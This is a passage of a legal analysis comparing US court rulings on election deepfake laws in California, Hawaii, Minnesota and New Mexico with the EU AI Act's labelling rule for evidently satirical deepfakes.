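Mendez concluded that the safe harbour offered "no refuge at all", because any maker of AI satire would feel compelled to use it. The hearing provides stronger support for this conclusion. After almost a year of litigation, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, even though it was the best-known example of the problem and Newsom had announced that he was making it illegal. A satirist could hardly be expected to know before posting what the state's lawyer would not say, so a cautious one would add the label every time.

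### The argument that a label destroys parody

Mendez had found that the label was compulsory in practice, so he treated it as compelled speech. He applied strict scrutiny, repeated his earlier finding that the text could fill the screen, and noted that a federal appeals court had rejected a health warning that took up only 20% of an advertisement. He then claimed, much more broadly, that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". He did not limit this claim to large disclaimers or explain how a disclaimer has this effect.

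The Onion had explained why in its 2022 brief to the US Supreme Court in *Novak v. City of Parma*. Anthony Novak had created a Facebook page imitating that of his local police department in Parma, Ohio, and posted mock announcements on it. Police arrested him, a jury acquitted him, and he sued. When a federal appeals court ruled that the officers were immune from his claim, he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and The Onion supported him.

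The Onion's lawyers argued that parody works by first being believed. The parodist imitates a serious form, such as a news report or a police notice, without signalling the joke. Readers take it seriously until they notice that the content is absurd and realise they have been fooled. They then see how much of the original's authority came from its style. A warning at the start prevents this, because readers never believe the imitation. The Supreme Court declined to hear Novak's case in 2023, so it never ruled on this argument.

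It explains Mendez's remark well. AB 2839 required text on the screen for the whole video, which would have removed the moment of belief. A mock campaign advertisement depends on that moment more than a cartoon does, because viewers are meant to take it for a familiar kind of political message before the candidate says something no candidate would say.

But The Onion's account of parody has a second stage, in which the audience works out the truth, and its lawyers argued that reasonable readers can do this without a disclaimer. That is plausible for a written story that becomes steadily more ridiculous, but less certain for a cloned voice over genuine footage, where the words may be the only clue and a viewer may stop watching before the absurd ones. The argument therefore supports parody that viewers can recognize much more than it supports a video that most would finish without suspecting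 anything.

The Attorney General of California made a similar point in defending the label, arguing that parody usually depends on the viewer realising that it is parody, so a label should not impair the message. The state and The Onion agree that the audience should eventually recognise the parody, but they disagree about when. The Onion is more persuasive about the timing, which matters a great deal to a joke.

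Even so, Mendez's statement is too general. *Hustler* printed a disclaimer at the foot of its mock advertisement about Jerry Falwell, and Kohls put the word "PARODY" in his title. Both evidently thought their jokes would survive. Those disclaimers were voluntary, and readers could easily miss them until they had taken in the content. A small notice at the end of a video might also leave the joke intact, but anyone who stopped watching early would miss it.

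The state had a more practical argument for putting the label inside the video. Kohls's title disappeared when Elon Musk reposted the file, but text in the footage would have stayed with it. Mendez did not address this argument in his ruling. It is the best justification for an embedded label, because the label would have told Musk's audience, who had no other notice, that the video was parody, but it does not justify text large enough to hide the picture.

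### Whether a smaller label would survive

California asked Mendez to judge the label requirement by the standard for campaign finance disclosures. Election laws commonly require political advertisements to disclose who paid for them, and courts review such requirements under "exacting scrutiny", which is somewhat easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The government must show a sufficiently important interest and a reasonable, narrowly tailored fit, but it need not choose the least restrictive means. The state relied on *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers California had applied the test to disclosure rules for political speech.

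The analogy has some force because both kinds of notice add a fact that helps voters judge a political message, and neither stops anyone from publishing. The Harris video even took the form of a campaign advertisement. However, a funding notice only identifies the speaker, while a parody label tells the audience how to interpret the message, which a satirist may want them to work out for themselves. Mendez rejected the comparison partly for this sort of reason, holding that any compelled words in a creative work are an imposition on the expression. He also held that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

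As a fallback, the state proposed deleting the size requirement and keeping the rest of the safe harbour. Mendez had already found the ban invalid, so only a labelling duty for satirists and for candidates who make deepfakes of themselves would have remained. Serious fakes meant to deceive would have needed no label. He held that a state could not justify requiring labels on jokes but not on serious fakes, and contrasted this arrangement with "broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled".

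That phrase suggests that a legislature might do better with a modest label on all materially deceptive election media. Such a label would not single out satire, and it would resemble the laws that most states with election deepfake rules already have. Without an exemption, it would still compel satirists to speak, and under Mendez's 2025 reasoning it would face strict scrutiny and the objection that labels ruin jokes. His 2024 remark about narrowly tailored labels is more encouraging, but he did not repeat it in 2025. A small label that applied to parody would probably fail before a judge who followed his 2025 reasoning, but would have a fair chance before one who accepted the comparison with campaign finance. Exempting parody, as New York does, would remove the satirists' complaint, though a court might still object to compelling other speakers.

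### The appeal and who is protected

California appears not to have appealed the AB 2839 judgment. The state instead appealed Mendez's ruling against AB 2655, the companion law about platforms, which he gave from the bench on 5 August. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, describes the appeal as a challenge to the injunction against AB 2655, and Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), which represents The Babylon Bee and Rickert, defends that injunction in its answering brief. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute causes confusion by reporting an appeal on 19 September 2025 directly after describing the AB 2839 judgment, and by wrongly saying that the district court never ruled on AB 2655. The usual 30-day period for appealing the AB 2839 judgment ended in late September 2025. No higher court has therefore reviewed what Mendez said about parody labels, and other judges are free to disagree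 with him.

Mendez's final order also protects fewer people than the provisional one. In 2024 he barred state officials from enforcing the blocked parts of AB 2839, without limiting the order to Kohls. Within a month, in *Kohls v. Bonta et al* (E.D. Cal. 2024), he confirmed that the order's "plain language" covered The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2025 order bars enforcement only against the three named plaintiffs. Mendez did not explain the change, but two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit.

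Another Californian satirist would therefore have to challenge the law again, citing Mendez's ruling as persuasive precedent. Private viewers might also sue, because AB 2839 gave that right to everyone who saw the video, and the injunction binds only state officials and those acting with them.

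## The reasonable-viewer test: challenges in Hawaii, Minnesota and New Mexico

The deepfake laws in Hawaii and Minnesota have no parody exemption, but their reasonable-viewer test excludes media that no ordinary viewer would believe. New Mexico's labelling law does not include the test and requires satirists to use the same label as everyone else. Satirists have sued in all three states.

### How the test is supposed to work

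The test is appealing because it protects satire that nobody would believe without requiring a judge to define satire, and because a deceiver gains nothing by calling a convincing fake a joke. For example, a video in which a governor promises to pave over the Pacific is lawful, however good the voice clone, because no reasonable viewer would believe the promise.

The reasonable-viewer test is hard to apply to satire that looks real. A viewer may believe that a cloned voice is genuine without believing that the candidate said those words. Legislators rarely specify which belief matters, or whether the imagined viewer sees the title and account name or only the file itself. Courts in Hawaii and Minnesota have now applied the test to satire in different ways.

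### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, made it an offence to distribute materially deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the law's four-part definition of such media: it had to be an advertisement, show a person doing or saying something they had not done or said, cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that they had, and be created with AI or other "digital technology". Almost any communication that took a side on a candidate or ballot question counted as an advertisement. The restrictions applied from February of each even-numbered year until the general election.

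A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but distribution with intent to cause violence was a felony. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived.

A distributor could avoid all this with a disclaimer stating that the media had been manipulated and showed something that did not occur. For video, the text had to match California's requirements for size and duration. Anyone who made the media from existing images, video or audio also had to cite the original sources, which California did not require of satirists. A collage might therefore have needed several citations as well as the disclaimer.

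According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs, legislators rejected requests for a parody and satire exemption (The Washington Times, 2026). Even if that is right, it does not show that legislators meant to cover satire, because they may have thought the definition already excluded it.

The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee, the satirical website that had also sued California, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green for re-election, and of Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled".

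The state's lawyers argued that no reasonable viewer could believe work that The Bee itself classified as satire. The satirists had to argue that their jokes could fool people, because plaintiffs who sue before anyone has prosecuted them must show that the law at least arguably covers what they plan to do. The Bee could point to readers who had mistaken its articles for news, fact-checkers who had investigated them, and headlines that had later come true.

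Judge Shanlyn Park agreed with the satirists on 30 January 2026. Park wrote that O'Brien's images "look remarkably like Governor Green" and would easily meet the reasonable-viewer part of the definition. But a picture can look exactly like Green without anyone believing that he posed with a sign cancelling free speech. The Trump endorsement is a better example of satire that might deceive a reasonable viewer, since politicians do make surprising endorsements. The evidence about The Bee has the same weakness as Judge Mendez's reasoning in California, because it shows that some people were fooled, which doesn't prove that a reasonable person would be. The evidence was enough for Park to find that the law arguably covered the plaintiffs' plans, which was all the ruling required, but it is much weaker support for the view that this satire was materially deceptive.

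Park also noted that state officials had argued that the act did not apply to the plaintiffs but had never promised not to enforce it against them.

### The dispute over counter-speech

The state conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject, so Park applied strict scrutiny. Unlike Mendez, Park did not find that the law discriminated by viewpoint on its face, since it covered flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. But Park expected it to discriminate in practice, because people are unlikely to sue over fakes that help them.

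Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, so the case depended on whether the state could have protected them while restricting speech less. On that question, the judge relied largely on two rival experts.

The state's expert, Alvarez, made the same argument as California's expert, that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread faster than corrections. The plaintiffs' expert, Lucas, replied that the same is true of written misinformation. Lucas also cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced both engagement with misinformation and its spread. Despite the competing evidence, Park found that targeted counter-speech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative".

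This is the least convincing part of the ruling. If Lucas is right about written misinformation, Hawaii may have singled out deepfakes unfairly, but that doesn't show that corrections work against either written misinformation or deepfakes. The fact-checking studies are more relevant, though slowing the spread of a fake does not change the minds of people who have already seen it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also decided the case on summary judgment, which is for cases without a genuine factual dispute and does not allow a judge to weigh conflicting evidence. In Park's defence, both sides had asked for a decision without a trial, and the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail.

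The experts were closer on media literacy. Lucas thought that teaching people to assess digital media and increasing their political knowledge would probably do more than a ban. Alvarez agreed that people with these skills are better at identifying political deepfakes and less likely to believe them, but warned that teaching them across the electorate would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that a state may not restrict speech to save money. Park is right about the law, but Alvarez had conceded only that the skills help people who have them. It is uncertain whether a state could teach them to enough voters before an election.

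The state's case was weakest on why its existing laws were not enough. Hawaii already makes it a crime to knowingly publish false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when, where or how to vote. The state's lawyers also admitted that much of what Act 191 restricted would be defamation anyway. They offered no evidence that these laws were inadequate, and Park counted that against the state.

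### What was wrong with Act 191

Park also found the act much too broad. It did not define "digital technology", and the term might include any edit to a photograph. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that the act could apply to a direct message that only one person saw.

The judge separately held that the act was unconstitutionally vague. Speakers had to estimate the risk that a post would harm a candidate or change votes, and enforcement officials could then make their own estimate, influenced by their politics. This standard gave satirists especially poor guidance, since people who post about a candidate during a campaign often hope to change votes.

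The reasonable-viewer test did not cause this vagueness, so a legislature could keep the test and remove the language about risk. The new law would still face strict scrutiny and Mendez's objection, which Park adopted, that labels spoil jokes.

The ruling came three days before the restrictions were due to resume for the 2026 election. It bars the officials from enforcing the act at all, whereas Mendez's final order protects only the named plaintiffs.

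In May 2026 Hawaii's officials settled the case by agreeing to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, and they chose not to appeal, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025). No appeals court will therefore review Park's treatment of the experts, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

### Minnesota and the labelled parody

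Minnesota's law, enacted in May 2023, has neither a parody exemption nor a safe harbour for labelled deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as a recording, image or other technological representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never happened. The law makes it a crime to disseminate one without the depicted person's consent within 90 days before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offence covers people who should have known that the deepfake was fake, so a person who carelessly reposts one can be liable, unlike in Vermont.

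In 2024 the legislature extended the law to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. A candidate who violates it must now give up the nomination or office. The maximum prison sentence is five years.

Christopher Kohls challenged the law in September 2024 over the Harris video. His co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's unlabelled post of the video. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, and the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, had to decide whether the law covered each plaintiff's post, but neither has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

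On 9 February, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) reasoned in *Kohls v. Ellison* that by labelling a video as parody, Kohls tells viewers not to take its statements as fact. A labelled parody is therefore not a deepfake under Minnesota law. Kohls had offered no evidence that he posted unlabelled videos, so he faced no threat of prosecution and had no standing to sue.

Kohls also argued that the law would reduce his advertising income by deterring people from sharing his work. The court answered that people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and that Kohls had not shown that the law had deterred anyone from sharing his work.

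The law arguably did apply to Franson. The state's lawyers insisted that even without a label, no reasonable person would think Harris had said these things, but Judge Colloton pointed out that their own expert had testified that users often cannot tell whether a deepfake is real. He also relied on evidence that a governor and a US senator (Gavin Newsom and Amy Klobuchar) had believed the video "was realistic". But both had complained that the video would mislead other people, which does not show that they were fooled themselves.

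So the same footage fell outside the law when Kohls posted it but arguably inside it when Franson did. This makes sense if the imagined viewer sees the whole post. Keeping the title is also a simple precaution for people who share a parody.

Kohls's lawyers objected to this reading of the statute when they asked all the Eighth Circuit's judges to rehear the case. They argued that the definition depends on how realistic a recording is, and that a written label beside the recording cannot make it less realistic (Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*). Their point about the word "realistic" is fair, but the definition also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and people use titles as well as footage to decide what to believe.

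Schulman and colleagues also complained that speakers cannot know whether Minnesota will later amend the law to remove this protection, but a legislature can amend any statute. The more immediate problem for Kohls is that Minnesota's courts have the final word on what the state's statutes mean and need not follow a federal court's reading. Colloton also did not explain how prominent a label has to be. Kohls had put "PARODY" in the title, and the video carried a disclaimer that its sounds or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". A joking account name or a hashtag might not be enough.

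### The same video in California

In California, Mendez had held that AB 2839 did cover the same video with the same title. He relied on viewers' mistakes, but those viewers may have seen Musk's post, which did not have the label.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. California's legislators specified what a parody label had to look like, and a YouTube title did not qualify. Minnesota's legislators wrote nothing about labels, so the Eighth Circuit could treat the title as one factor in what a viewer believes.

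The courts also required different amounts of proof. Judges in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Hawaii and California, accept a plaintiff's reading of a law for standing if it is arguable. The Eighth Circuit itself decided that Minnesota's law did not cover Kohls's videos. Provinzino has written that it is "not entirely clear" which approach the Eighth Circuit requires. The Hawaii and Minnesota rulings are therefore less contradictory than they look, because Park could find that Hawaii's law arguably covered some satire without deciding that a prosecutor would win.

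Kohls won an injunction in California because the law covered his video, but lost in Minnesota because that state's law did not. The Minnesota ruling would help him if a prosecutor charged him over a labelled parody, but he has no order preventing such a charge.

### Franson's delay

Franson, who had voted for the law, had standing but did not get a preliminary injunction because she had waited too long. She and Kohls asked for one in October 2024, more than sixteen months after the law was enacted. A preliminary injunction is an emergency measure, and the judges thought the delay undercut any claim of urgency.

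The legislator argued that the 2024 amendments had changed her position and that there had been no federal elections in 2023. Colloton replied that the amendments affected only the timing and penalties, and that state and local elections took place that year. Schulman and colleagues countered that delay should matter only when it is too late to prevent the harm, because a law that restricts speech does as much damage in its tenth year as in its first. That argument is persuasive in general, but less so for a legislator who helped pass the law.

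The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) case page. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, where her delay may matter less, and Kohls can offer more evidence of standing.

If the case reaches the constitutional question, Minnesota will also have to address whether counter-speech is enough to counteract deepfakes. Its attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted two expert declarations concluding that it is not. One, by Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and Judge Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. The invented citation does not show that Hancock's conclusion was wrong, but the state now has one fewer expert to support it.

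### X Corp.'s challenge

X Corp. sued over the same law in 2025, arguing that it violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicted with Section 230. Provinzino paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let the Section 230 claim proceed, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported.

In December 2025 Provinzino rejected that claim, again for lack of standing. The offence requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with that intent. Its lawyer admitted as much in court. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, she wrote that the company "is agnostic about a user's motivation".

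The constitutional claims remain undecided, and the court is holding Kohls and Franson's case for possible coordination with the other case. Minnesota's law has therefore gone three and a half years and two general elections without a ruling on whether it is constitutional.

### New Mexico without the test

New Mexico's HB 182, in force since May 2024, defines materially deceptive media without requiring that a reasonable viewer, or anyone else, find it believable. According to the definition quoted in The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the media must show a person in speech or conduct that did not happen, reach the public without that person's consent, and be at least partly a product of AI.

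Anyone who creates, produces or pays for an "advertisement" containing such media must add a notice that it "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". As in Hawaii, the term includes any public communication that refers to a candidate or ballot question, not only paid commercials. In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout and be large enough to read easily. The duty applies all year, and the State Ethics Commission can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, with a maximum of $20,000. News stories and editorials are exempt, but a separate provision permits satire and parody only with the same notice.

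The Bee sued the commission's members on 11 August 2026, a week after posting a mock tourism advertisement for New Mexico. In one scene, an AI-generated version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice who was on the November ballot, rules against "any other amendment that lets people do things". Hawaii or Minnesota could plausibly have argued that no reasonable viewer would believe the scene, but that argument is irrelevant in New Mexico, where the clip needs a label however absurd it is.

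In an advisory opinion of July 2025, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wrote that the provision on satire "merely repeats" the general labelling duty. Relying on Mendez's 2024 ruling, he concluded that this part of the law was "likely unconstitutional on its face". The opinion does not bind the commission, and The Babylon Bee says that the commissioners have not promised to leave satirists alone.

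HB 182 also created a separate offence of distributing deceptive media within 90 days of an election. It requires intent to mislead voters, according to The Washington Times (2026), and its satire exemption again depends on the label. Sincere satirists should not need the exemption, because they expect the audience to get the joke and so do not intend to mislead anyone.

The Bee's lawyers repeat the counter-speech argument that succeeded in Hawaii, and say New Mexico's officials never explored public education or corrections as alternatives. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* listed the case as active in mid-August, and no ruling has been reported since. The labelling duty therefore appears to have applied throughout the November election.

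### Protection or guesswork

The reasonable-viewer test gives speakers real protection for absurd content. For example, New Mexico's law covers the Thomson clip, but a law with the test should not.

Speakers have to guess whether the law covers realistic satire. Kohls had about as favourable a case as one could expect, because his video had the word "parody" in its title and the state itself argued that it was harmless. He still needed an appeal and more than sixteen months to learn that the law did not cover him, and Minnesota's courts need not follow that ruling. Someone with an unlabelled video has less to rely on. The state argued that nobody would believe the unlabelled Harris video either, but the judges disagreed.

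A voluntary label reduces the risk, at least in Minnesota, and a word in the title burdens a satirist much less than large text across the picture. But The Bee refuses to label its work because it thinks a label spoils the joke. Under Colloton's reasoning, a satirist may also lose the protection when someone reposts the file without its title.

New Mexico's rule is easier to predict, since a satirist who uses AI to depict a candidate without consent needs a label. But it also burdens jokes that nobody would believe, which outweighs the benefit of predictability for satirists and does little for voters. The reasonable-viewer test is better for speakers, although wrongly guessing what a reasonable viewer would believe can be more serious where the penalty is criminal, as it is in Minnesota.

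Officials could remove some of the guesswork without new legislation. Hawaii's lawyers told Park that self-described satire could not meet the definition, and the attorney general could have published that view as a commitment not to prosecute. Private parties could still have sued, and a later attorney general could have withdrawn the commitment, but satirists would have had some assurance during the 2026 campaign.

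## The EU rule for "evidently" satirical deepfakes

The European Union does not ban political deepfakes, but Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, whatever its subject. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they must still disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". An evidently satirical deepfake can therefore have a less prominent label.

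The Act does not define satire or explain when it is evident. Most of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the rule, so those authorities will probably start from them.

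### Who has to label a deepfake

The duty falls on the deployer, a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that are not purely personal. The European Commission interprets authority as deciding whether and how to use the system. An advertising agency that chooses to use AI in a client's commercial is therefore a deployer. Its employees are not, nor is a client that left the choice to the agency.

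Individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media are not "deployers" under the AI Act, so they have no labelling duty. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that this changes if they gain "an economic benefit on a regular basis" from the activity or otherwise do it as a business. Christopher Kohls would be a deployer because he earns advertising income from his videos. Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Hawaii's governor for her Facebook followers, probably would not be, unless the posts earned money.

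Living in California would not exempt Kohls from the duty, because deployers outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will see their work. The Commission gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. The Harris video needs no label, because the duty does not apply to deepfakes made before 2 August 2026.

Someone who merely shares a deepfake is not a deployer, so Elon Musk would have had no duty under Article 50 to label the Harris video when he reposted it. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms and broadcasters to preserve labels, but the AI Act does not make them liable if they fail to. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

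These limits leave a large gap. An unpaid hoaxer can post a convincing, unlabeled fake of a politician, and other people can spread it, without anyone breaching Article 50(4). The hoaxer may still be liable under other laws, and the company that provides the AI tool must embed a machine-readable mark in the file, but viewers can't see that mark. The exclusion protects amateurs whether they mean to joke or deceive, while a professional comedian must label a deepfake made as a joke.

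### The four parts of the deepfake definition

The definition in Article 3(60) of the Act covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio and video. The European Commission divides the rest into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

The content must closely resemble its subject, but need not be identical. The subject must be an "existing" person, object, place, entity or event, and a person's voice is enough. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician counts. The content must also "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

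Much satire falls outside this definition and needs no label. The Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing in human language about cheese. An AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture is not a deepfake either. The *South Park*-style cartoon from the Blakeman campaign in New York would be a harder case, because it paired obvious drawings with realistic cloned voices of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani.

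Most US legislators left open whether viewers have to believe what a cloned voice says or only that the voice is genuine. The EU definition settles this with the words "authentic or truthful". The Commission explains that content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, and truthful if it is factually correct. Because the definition says "or", a false appearance of either should be enough, so a clip can be a deepfake even if nobody believes its claims.

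The definition also refers to "a person", while many American laws refer to a reasonable person. The Commission tells deployers to consider everyone reasonably likely to see the content, rather than an average viewer. This includes children, elderly people and people who know little about AI, and content that would fool them may be a deepfake. An American court applying a reasonable-viewer test could disregard viewers who are unusually easy to fool, but an EU authority might not.

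The EU rule also applies whether or not the maker intended to deceive anyone, whereas intent would matter in Texas. Ignoring intent is easier to defend for a labelling duty than for a crime, because a deepfake can mislead viewers by accident.

Context can still take content out of the definition of a deepfake. A scene might not falsely appear authentic if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be genuine, as with ordinary special effects in a film. A comedy programme could argue that its viewers expect fakes. But the Commission thinks digital replicas of real actors are likely to be deepfakes even in films, so this argument would be weak for a realistic clone of a politician.

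### When satire is evident

Article 50(4) does not mention parody. The European Commission describes satirical works as those "intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures" through humorous techniques such as irony, mockery and pastiche. A parody that criticises its target fits this description, but an affectionate imitation would have to qualify as a creative, fictional or analogous work. Article 50(4) treats all of these categories the same way.

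A satirical purpose is not enough, because the satire must also be evident to the people who see it. The Commission gives three signs:

- The style is typical of satire, for instance because it uses irony or exaggeration.
- The context suggests satire, such as a website or venue that people associate with it.
- The audience expects satire.

Content whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience" does not qualify for the lighter duty and needs the ordinary label. The EU thus combines the two approaches that divide American states, using the maker's purpose to decide whether a work is satire and the audience's perception to decide whether the lighter duty applies.

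Under the EU definition, a work can be both a deepfake and evidently satirical, because viewers can recognise that a video is mocking a minister while wrongly thinking that the footage of the minister is real. Similarly, in the Commission's film examples, cinema audiences know that a story is invented, but they may not know that a computer made the actor's face. New York's law also raises the question of how a work can falsely appear real and still be recognised as satire, but the EU definition provides a better answer.

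The Commission's guidance is less satisfactory when the audience is mixed. It tells deployers to consider the viewers who are easiest to mislead when deciding whether content is a deepfake. For evident satire, it refers only to "the audience" and to the people exposed to the work, without specifying how many of them must understand it. If even the most easily misled viewers must understand the satire, the lighter duty will cover little beyond broad and obvious humour, but if it's enough for most viewers to understand, those most likely to be fooled will get the less noticeable label. The Commission's instruction to interpret the categories strictly supports the more demanding test, but doesn't settle the matter.

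The problem is worst for satire that only insiders recognise, such as a clip from an account whose followers know that everything on it is a joke. Deployers do not have to consider people beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee, so they could rely on the followers' knowledge if the clip appeared only on a subscribers' page. The law firm Reed Smith points out that this is harder to argue for content designed to be copied and shared. Most political satirists want people to share their work, and if they post it on an open social media feed, they can hardly claim that they could not foresee strangers seeing it.

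The European Commission says that when a deepfake is both informative and creative, its informative character "should always prevail" and the ordinary label applies. This prevents a propagandist from qualifying for a smaller label by adding a few jokes to a false report. But applied literally, it would also deny the lighter duty to a comedy programme that explains a real tax proposal before mocking it, even if every viewer knew it was comedy. "Always" is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own requirement to assess each work individually.

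### What the lighter label looks like

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code by Bontcheva, Bechmann, Pedreschi and colleagues, sets out the practical rules. It appeared on 10 June. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found on 8 July that the code adequately covered the labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Deployers who have not signed can comply in other ways, but they must be able to show that their methods are adequate.

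Commitment 3 of the code covers evidently satirical works and the other creative categories. Their label is the same as for any other deepfake, and its main element is the capital letters "AI". Deployers can use a free EU icon or design their own. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to also state whether AI generated or modified the content. This wording did well in user tests.

The main difference is where the label goes. Online, a satirist can put it beside the video or image instead of in it, as long as viewers can see it without clicking anything. For an exhibition or cinema screening, it can go on a leaflet or entrance ticket.

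The label must appear by the time viewers first encounter the deepfake and stay long enough for them to notice it easily. The code doesn't specify a minimum number of seconds. It lists end credits as a possible place for the label, which is odd because the audience has already seen the deepfake by then. A cautious satirist would also put the label in the description.

The table compares these rules with the EU's ordinary label and with the one California required for parody under AB 2839.

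| | Ordinary EU label | EU label for evident satire | California's parody label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "AI", ideally with "generated" or "modified" | The same | A statement that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" |
| Place in an online video | In the picture, or in an overlay that seems to be part of it | May be beside the picture | In the picture |
| Duration | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals | Long enough for viewers to notice it easily | The whole video |
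| Size | Any size that is clear | Any size that is clear | At least as large as the largest other text |
| Audio | Spoken notice at the start, with reminders where appropriate | A label beside the player, or a spoken notice if there is no screen | Spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes |

The European label is much easier on satirists because it can be small and doesn't identify the work as a joke. But if Judge Mendez was right that a mandatory disclaimer ruins a joke, the EU's two requirements conflict, because no label could both inform the viewer and leave the work unharmed. The Commission gives priority to disclosure, saying that deployers must label satirical deepfakes "in any case" clearly and by the time of first exposure.

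The EU label also gives viewers less information. Bontcheva and colleagues state that it indicates whether content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. A candidate's genuine advertisement might carry the same icon because it includes an AI-generated crowd scene. Someone who saw "AI modified" beside the Harris video would learn that something in it was artificial, but might still think Harris had said the words.

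A label beside the video is also easily lost, as Kohls's title was when Musk reposted the file. The code encourages deployers to work with distributors to preserve labels, but it can't require a stranger who reposts the video to keep them. The ordinary label avoids this problem because it is normally part of the picture. The lighter duty therefore depends heavily on the satire remaining evident when the video is separated from its original page.

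### A mocked politician and a fake bulletin

The European Commission's examples of satire include an altered image that places a real politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise in a humorous manner" the politician's policies. Suppose a satirical magazine uses AI to show a transport minister, who has just cut rail funding, pushing a stalled train, and publishes the picture on its own website.

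The magazine is a deployer. The picture could well be a deepfake, because it shows a real person in a physically possible situation and some readers might take it for a publicity stunt. But it should qualify as evidently satirical, because it criticises a policy by exaggeration and appears in a satirical magazine whose readers expect jokes. A small "AI" icon beside the picture would therefore be enough.

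The result would be different if the picture showed the minister asleep during a debate on rail funding. It might still be meant as mockery, but nothing in it would be exaggerated, and many people on social media would take it for an ordinary news photograph. The magazine would then need to put the icon in the picture itself.

A deadpan news bulletin is a harder case. Suppose a comedy company clones a well-known newsreader and has the clone calmly announce that the government will charge pedestrians for using pavements at rush hour. The graphics copy those of a real broadcaster, and nobody laughs. The Commission does not discuss fake bulletins, but it lists as a deepfake a recording in which the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters discuss the news. The bulletin would almost certainly be a deepfake too.

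The company's purpose is satirical, but the bulletin is styled as news, and viewers who recognise the newsreader would expect news. The absurd policy is the only clue that the bulletin is satire. If it appeared in the company's own app among other sketches, the context might make the satire evident. On an open social media feed, it would be ambiguous whether the bulletin was satire, and the ordinary label would have to appear in the picture from the start. If the bulletin also included real news, the informative part would need the ordinary label wherever it appeared.

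In its brief to the US Supreme Court, The Onion defended this kind of parody, in which the audience has to believe the imitation briefly. An "AI" icon in the first second would weaken that belief, though less than the word "parody" would. Some viewers would assume they were watching a genuine bulletin with an artificial presenter, which would preserve the joke but leave them with a false belief about pavement charges.

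If the company published the joke as an AI-written article instead, a different part of Article 50(4) would apply. AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says the review must include fact-checking, which a deliberately false story could hardly pass. The company would have to argue that the joke does not inform the public, but the Commission counts communicating opinions as informing, and satire usually communicates opinions.

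### Parody and satire in the European courts

European judges had defined parody and satire before the AI Act, though for other purposes. The leading copyright case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014). Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out a calendar whose cover adapted a Belgian comic book to attack the mayor of Ghent. The comic's rights holders sued.

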